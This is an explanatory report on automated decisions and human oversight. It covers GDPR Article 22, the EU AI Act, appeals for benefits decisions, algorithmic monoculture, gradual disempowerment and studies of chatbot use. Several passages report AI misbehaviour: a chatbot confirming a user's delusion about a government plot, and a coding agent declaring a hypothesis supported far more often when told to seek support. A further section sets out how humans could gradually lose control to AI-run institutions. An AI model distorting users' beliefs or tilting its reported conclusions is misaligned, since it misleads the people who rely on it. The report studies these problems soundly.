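Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

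Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an officer click "approve". European data protection authorities say in their guidance that such token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The European Court of Justice addressed a related loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and the company argued that only the lender made decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could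 say that it had not decided anything.

The judgment makes the difference between formal and real authority legally significant. It does not set a percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score, but the German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. An organisation that measures how often its staff follow a score when they would otherwise have disagreed will have better evidence of who really makes the decisions than one that can only show that a person signed them.

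Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems used to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

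These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so until the later dates a claimant may have a right to contest an automated decision made by a system that nobody was required to design for effective oversight.

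### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. His second is that promising human oversight makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so a government may adopt one that it could not otherwise have defended. If the system then fails, the officer who was supposed to oversee it becomes the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failure.

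Green would put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

Defenders of oversight can reply that employers can improve the conditions in which reviewers work. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and does not claim that it never can. A better reply is that rules like Article 22, besides catching errors, give people the right to be heard by someone who can make an exception. They would lose that right if lawmakers abolished the requirement without replacing it.

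Review by institutions can also fail. The Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet without the most important fact. Green's rule could also keep a bad human process in place while an agency gathers evidence about a better system, since officers' decisions rarely have to pass such a test. It would be fairer to require the same evidence about the human process and the automated system.

Green's argument is most convincing when an agency uses human review to justify a system that would be unacceptable without it. Suppose an agency will accept wrongful suspensions in 2 per cent of cases, and its system recommends them in 5 per cent. Officers must then catch at least 60 per cent of these errors. If a test with planted errors shows that they catch only 30 per cent, 3.5 per cent of cases will still end in a wrongful suspension, and the agency should not use the system for this purpose, regardless of its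 oversight policy.

### What a workable appeal needs

Even a good system will make some wrong decisions, so the people affected need a way to object that does not depend on luck or money. The failures above suggest what a benefits agency would have to provide:

1. A notice that states the decision, the facts behind it and the part a system played. The European Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that handing over a formula is not an adequate explanation. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be.
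2. The evidence, including the system's known faults and a record of any changes to the data. Castleton needed this and could not get it.
3. A reviewer who did not approve the original decision, who can reverse it, and who reads the claimant's evidence before she sees the score.
4. A burden of proof that stays with the agency. A score or an estimate can justify asking questions, but the claimant should not have to disprove it with payslips from five years ago.
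5. A named office with a deadline, which people can reach by telephone or in person as well as online.
6. Continued payment until the appeal ends, at least where losing the income would do lasting harm.

Continuing payments during an appeal costs the agency money. If the benefit is £400 a fortnight and appeals take four weeks, the agency pays £800 to each person who appeals and loses, and may not get it back. If it stops payments instead, each person who appeals and wins has to live for four weeks without the £800 they were owed. The agency can reduce both costs by deciding appeals faster.

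Individual appeals will still leave most errors uncorrected if few people appeal. Suppose the agency suspends 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of the 100 appeal and 16 succeed, 84 remain wrongly suspended. The agency would have reversed 1.6 per cent of its suspensions, although 10 per cent were wrong. A low reversal rate may mean only that the people affected were ill, frightened or unaware that they could object.

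Software makes it possible to correct errors for people who never complain. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrongful suspensions have the same cause, a misread employment date, and 10 of the 16 successful appeals reveal it. If the agency searches its files for the same fault, it can restore payments to the other 50 people, correcting 66 errors instead of 16. A named official with access to all the files should be responsible for the search, because a reviewer who sees one appeal at a time may not notice the pattern.

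The agency can also test its appeals process by taking closed cases in which it later established that the suspension was wrong, removing identifying details and submitting them as new appeals. If reviewers uphold many of these suspensions, the agency should find out whether they lacked the evidence, time or authority to reverse them.

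## Judging dependence across organisations and society

An appeal can correct one office's mistake, but it helps less if every other office a person turns to uses the same system and makes the same mistake. Each office may have tested the system carefully and had good reasons to buy it. Someone has to examine all of these purchases together to find out whether their combined effect is harmful, and a single office doesn't have the data to do that and isn't responsible for doing it.

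### When every office makes the same mistake

Suppose three offices each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly refuse the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per cent of cases. If they share one system and give it the same information, all three err on the same people, so the figure is 5 per cent, which is 400 times as high. For 10,000 eligible people who apply to all three offices, the results are:

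| Offices that wrongly refuse a person | People, if errors are independent | People, if the offices share one system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,574 | 9,500 |
| One | 1,354 | 0 |
| Two | 71 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 500 |

The offices make about 1,500 wrong refusals whether or not they share a system. With a shared system, fewer people are wrongly refused, but those people are refused by every office. This matters most when one acceptance is enough. A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can still take a job at another, but stays unemployed if every employer rejects them.

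When many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), their main result is that monoculture can reduce welfare even if the shared algorithm is better than any alternative each decision-maker has.

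Suppose two lenders employ officers who independently turn away 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants, and a program would turn away only 4 per cent. Each lender can reduce its own error rate by buying the program. But if both buy it, they turn away the same people, so 4 per cent of the creditworthy people who try both lenders get no loan, compared with 0.25 per cent before. The lenders also lose business, because out of 10,000 such people they now lend to 9,600 instead of 9,975.

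These calculations assume that separate decision-makers err independently, which is rarely true. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each system independently gets half the hard cases wrong and all the others right. Each system still errs in 5 per cent of cases, but three separately built systems would all err in 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25 per cent. Sharing one system would therefore make errors common to all three decision-makers four times as frequent, rather than the 400 times calculated when all errors are independent. Human officers also share prejudices and training manuals, so replacing them with one system may increase the overlap in errors less than the first example suggests.

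Raghavan himself has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that it raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which the same people lose out everywhere, and find the remaining objections to have some force but not to be decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers act selfishly on shared advice, and finds no grave risk in the kind of market it models. In Peng and Garg's model of larger markets, as described in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), monoculture helped applicants find suitable matches but made outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

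These results don't remove the concern about exclusion, because total welfare can stay high while a few people do very badly. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that most earlier research took the employer's perspective, examining whether an algorithm saved money or obeyed discrimination law. An applicant's prospects depend on the decisions of many employers, and those decisions are linked when the employers share a supplier.

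Markets sometimes correct for monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose among carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's rules. A popular carrier can fill up or raise its prices, which sends work to others. Decisions about benefits claims have no prices to adjust, so a similar correction would have to come from an appeal or a different system.

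*Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that, for many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. An appeals office could therefore use a second model, just as accurate as the first, to find cases for a person to examine.

Agencies that use the same supplier's system also lose it at the same time. Suppose ten such agencies each plan to borrow 50 assessors during an outage from the same staffing firm, which has 120. Each plan works if only one agency needs help, but if the shared system stops, the ten agencies need 500 assessors at once.

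### Do AI agents make research more alike?

Science corrects its errors partly because different teams try different methods, so researchers worry that AI agents will make analyses more alike. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that this doesn't always happen. They reused a project in which 73 research teams had analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each did the analysis 20 times without human help, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

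The agents used a range of specifications, which are particular combinations of variables, sample and statistical model. Codex produced about 18 per run, close to the human teams' 16, and Claude Code produced 53. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human one, yet their estimates were mostly similar to the human teams'. There were some signs of uniformity. Codex used the same basic regression method in 95 per cent of its runs, and both agents differed from the human results in the same direction on a combined measure of support for social policy.

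The agents were more vulnerable when they interpreted their results. In a further test, the researchers told them to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Researchers in a field could therefore use varied methods and still agree on a wrong conclusion if many of them gave their agents such instructions.

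Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification the agents tried, whereas the Anthropic trial counted the one option the agent preferred. Their result therefore need not conflict with the trial's finding that the agent nearly always picked the same options when left to itself, since an agent can try 50 methods and still recommend the same one each time. The agents in the newer study also worked alone, so the study cannot show whether people who use them become more alike.

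Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies of creative work in which generative AI improved the quality or novelty of individual people's work but made different people's ideas and stories more similar. Researchers could see this loss of variety only when they compared different people's work.

### How models could shape their own training data

Developers train language models on records of what people write and do. If models influence those people, later models will learn partly from behaviour that earlier models shaped. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this feedback from model collapse, in which models lose information because developers train them on text that other models generated. A developer can reduce model collapse by filtering out synthetic text or keeping older data, but filtering does not help when a person wrote the text herself and got her opinion from a chatbot.

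Such a loop does not have to get worse with each round. Let h be the percentage of people who would choose option A unaided, and f the share of decisions in which people simply adopt the model's choice. Suppose each new model recommends A as often as people chose it in the last round, b, plus a bias of d percentage points. The next percentage choosing A is

(1 − f)·h + f·(b + d),

which settles at h + f·d / (1 − f). With a bias of 4 points, people end up choosing A 4 points more often than they would have unaided if f is one half, and 36 points more often if f is 0.9. Without any bias, the result returns to h.

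The drift stays within limits because people who decide for themselves still want what they wanted before. If their preferences instead shift each round to match what everyone last chose, the total rises by f·d points per round, or 2 points when f is one half, until it reaches a ceiling. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are concerned about this possibility and doubt that a human baseline free of AI influence will still exist. They acknowledge that nobody has studied the complete loop.

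To show that models shift people's choices and that those choices then shift later models, researchers would need evidence for each step. They could randomly give some people access to a model for several months, then take it away and see whether their unaided choices had moved towards those the model tends to make. They would also have to show that such choices enter later training data and that models trained on them move further in the same direction. They could test the effect of training by comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained on data from heavy users and one on data from similar people who had no access. Comparing old and new models isn't enough, because tastes may have changed for other reasons.

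According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, the uniformity of advice depends partly on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much users' prompts differ and how often people act on the advice. Personalised systems or distrust of algorithms could reduce uniformity. AI could also make choices more varied if it gives people information they previously lacked.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

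In *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society through many small steps. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, both summarise the argument. It can be set out as four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Economies, states and cultures run on human labour, thought and consent, so people can demand better treatment by stopping work, buying elsewhere or voting.
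2. AI can increasingly supply what institutions now need from people.
3. Competition rewards institutions that replace people. A company that keeps its staff may lose to a cheaper rival, and a government that holds back may fear falling behind another country.
4. People find it hard to regain lost influence, because replacing them has weakened the means they would use to regain it.

If benefits officers go on strike today, payments stop and a minister has to negotiate. Once software processes the claims, the minister can ignore a strike. No single software purchase was meant to remove the officers' leverage, and each may have helped claimants get paid faster.

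Sharma and colleagues add that people working with AI will probably displace people working alone before AI systems displace both groups. If teams of people and AI are more efficient but their work reflects the model's values more than the people's, institutions could drift away from what people want while people still hold the jobs.

One objection is that institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing them. Governments pay pensions to citizens who will never work again, because the law requires it, voters support it and many officials think it right. A defender can reply that pensioners vote, and that workers won many such protections when employers and states needed their labour. There is no historical test of either view, because no large society has yet run without human labour.

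Others object that adoption is too slow for people to lose control before they notice. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 22 per cent of American businesses were using AI by August 2026, and a business can use AI without replacing anyone. But among companies with at least 250 employees, the share rose from 33 to 42 per cent between January and August, which is not slow. Gradual adoption gives people time to respond, but only if they can see what is changing and are willing to act.

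People can also regulate AI or refuse to use it. Australia stopped Robodebt and repaid its victims, although the scheme had removed the officers who once checked each case. This is good evidence that people can reverse a bad delegation today, but weaker evidence that they could do so in a future where governments need their citizens less. The courts, voters and officials who ended Robodebt still had the influence that people are expected to lose in that future. It is also difficult for individuals to refuse AI when their competitors use it, so refusal may require a law that binds all of them.

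Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that delegation leads to permanent disempowerment has to show how all of these would fail, and evidence for one step of the argument does not establish the next.

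The argument also treats people as a single group. The influence that workers lose may pass to the companies and officials who control the AI, who would then gain power over other people. Competition law and labour protections already deal with problems of this kind, though perhaps not well enough. The fourth premise is the least certain, and institutions can still affect whether it comes true by keeping the means to reverse a delegation while that is easy.

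### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment on a smaller scale, in how individuals use a chatbot. They used automated classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's models. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

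Severe potential for distorting a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions was rare. The most common kind involved beliefs, such as when the AI confirmed a delusion about a government plot, and occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

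Personal subjects carried much more risk. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In some, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner and seemed to send them unchanged. There were signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted the messages they had sent and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

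In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got higher ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when people had acted against their values, often because they regretted it. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, since the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed.

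The classifiers made mistakes, and the study covered only one company's chatbot. The researchers counted conversations instead of following people, so their data can't show how many people were affected or what happened to them later. They think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who acted on bad advice and never returned would not be counted as harmed.

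### Consequential tasks and who directs them

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* reports one group's finding that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. The full results, in Shao, Zhao and colleagues' *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), are more qualified. The Stanford team studied 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. They classified a task as consequential if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or had a high internal cost, and as high-stakes if it was irreversible or had major public, financial or legal effects.

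Of the conversations that could be assessed, 44 per cent were consequential and another 12 per cent were high-stakes. But 34 per cent of conversations contained no task to act on. If the combined 56 per cent applies only to the rest, about 37 per cent of all conversations were consequential or high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24 per cent.

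Shao and colleagues found that people led the work with AI assisting in 72 per cent of conversations, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18 per cent. The AI worked this way in 59 per cent of conversations for making slide presentations and 5 per cent of those for personal medical guidance. People used the output unchanged in 21 per cent of the most trivial conversations and 13 per cent of the high-stakes ones, which suggests that they take more care when more is at stake.

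Leading a conversation with an AI is weaker evidence of real authority than it seems. A person can choose the task, ask follow-up questions and rewrite the answer but still adopt the AI's view of what matters, as most experts did in the Anthropic trial. Bringing consequential work to an AI also isn't delegation if the person checks the result properly, which may happen after the conversation ends.

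The study left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which the AI acts most independently. Its classifications are also uncertain. The researchers refined the AI's labelling instructions until its labels matched their own on ten conversations for each question, which shows little about how well the instructions worked on other conversations. The ten came from a public collection of chats, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on that collection produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Nobody could read the Claude conversations to correct the errors, because the method protects users' privacy.

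### Heavy use and dependence

Neither study measures how many people or organisations could stop using AI. How much someone uses it does not show whether they depend on it. A translator might use it all day and still be able to finish the work without it, a little later. A man who asks a chatbot only once a month which of his medicines he can take together depends on it if he has no doctor or pharmacist to ask.

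Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring dependence with their scale for reliance. They rated a person as moderately reliant if she had difficulty functioning without the AI and was distressed when it was unavailable, and as severely reliant if she could not function without it. They analysed 3,850 conversations at these two levels, or about one in 390 of the full sample. In about a quarter of them, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. Taking the chatbot away could harm those people unless somebody replaced it.

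Sharma and colleagues would count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values.

Heavy users sometimes suspect that they are becoming dependent. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. They reported getting much more done and taking on work outside their expertise, but some worried about losing deeper technical skills or the ability to supervise the AI's work. Only testing them without the AI could show whether those worries were justified.

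### How worried experts are

Experts disagree about how serious over-reliance is compared with other risks from AI. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants considered 24 risks over the next five years.

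"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but only twentieth by expected severity. Different people produced the two rankings, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, while everyone chose top concerns from the full list. The severity scale may also have favoured sudden disasters. Its highest level meant harm such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which is easier to imagine from a cyberattack than from a slow loss of judgement.

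Two related risks ranked much higher. Experts gave AI-driven concentration of power an 18 per cent chance of causing harm at that highest level by 2030 if institutions carried on as usual, and 11 per cent if they took practical, affordable precautions. The figures were about 17 and 7 per cent for competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. The gradual disempowerment argument relies on both mechanisms, though the experts were not rating that argument.

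These percentages are averages of expert opinion. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and in earlier research such specialists gave higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did. The study is therefore more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how likely any of them is. The experts also thought that users and the public were most exposed to dependence, but that developers and governments were most responsible for reducing it.

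### Indicators to track

An agency can collect most of the following figures itself, but a regulator needs them from many agencies to see how much those agencies depend on the same things.

| Indicator | What to record | Where there are data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | The supplier and the underlying model for each kind of decision | Agencies' contracts; the Census figures count AI users |
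| Cost and time to switch | Money and months needed to move to another system or back to staff | Contracts state notice periods; a trial switch would show the rest |
| Share of decisions reversed | Changes by reviewers and on appeal, alongside the error rate in a random sample | Case files; researchers have counted how often bail judges overruled an algorithm |
| Staff able to work unaided | Speed and accuracy without the system | Small studies of doctors; an agency's own drills |
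| Whether refusal is a real option | The extra delay, cost and risk of asking for a person | Surveys or test applications could supply them |

A regulator can measure how concentrated suppliers are by adding up the squares of their shares of decisions. The result is the chance that two decisions picked at random came from the same supplier. If one supplier handles 70 per cent of decisions and three others handle 10 per cent each, the figure is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. But if one of the small suppliers resells the large one's model, the true figure is 0.8² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.66, so the regulator needs to ask which model each supplier uses.

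Different models can still make the same mistakes. To measure this, the regulator can use cases with known answers and divide the share of eligible people whom every office refuses by the share it would expect if the offices' errors were independent. In the example of the three offices, this ratio was 400 with a shared system and 100 with separate systems that tended to fail on the same hard cases. A high ratio after offices have changed suppliers would show that the change did little to make their errors independent.

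The time an agency needs to switch systems matters mainly in relation to how much notice it would get. If a supplier can end the contract with three months' notice and a replacement takes nine months to install, the agency has to manage without a system for six months. If its staff cannot do that, the agency depends on the supplier, however good the system is, and will find it hard to refuse a price rise.

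A right to refuse means little if using it leaves people much worse off. Suppose a claimant can ask an officer to decide her case but must then wait twelve weeks instead of two. Few people without savings will choose the officer, and the agency may wrongly conclude that claimants prefer the system. It should record how many claimants ask for an officer, how much longer they wait, and whether their claims succeed as often. Employees also need a real option to refuse, which an officer lacks if her target is set on the assumption that she uses the software.

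Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to provide this information. Saeri and colleagues studied company documents and found that only 6 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged the risk of over-reliance, and 4 the risk that people would lose agency by delegating key decisions. None acknowledged the risk of concentration of power. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies are managing risks they don't mention.

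Compulsory reporting might change what companies do as well as what they disclose. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government required them to report. Dependence has no common unit like a tonne of carbon, so a regulator could start with facts that are easy to verify, such as who supplies the model, how much notice the supplier must give, and when the agency last worked for a day without the model.
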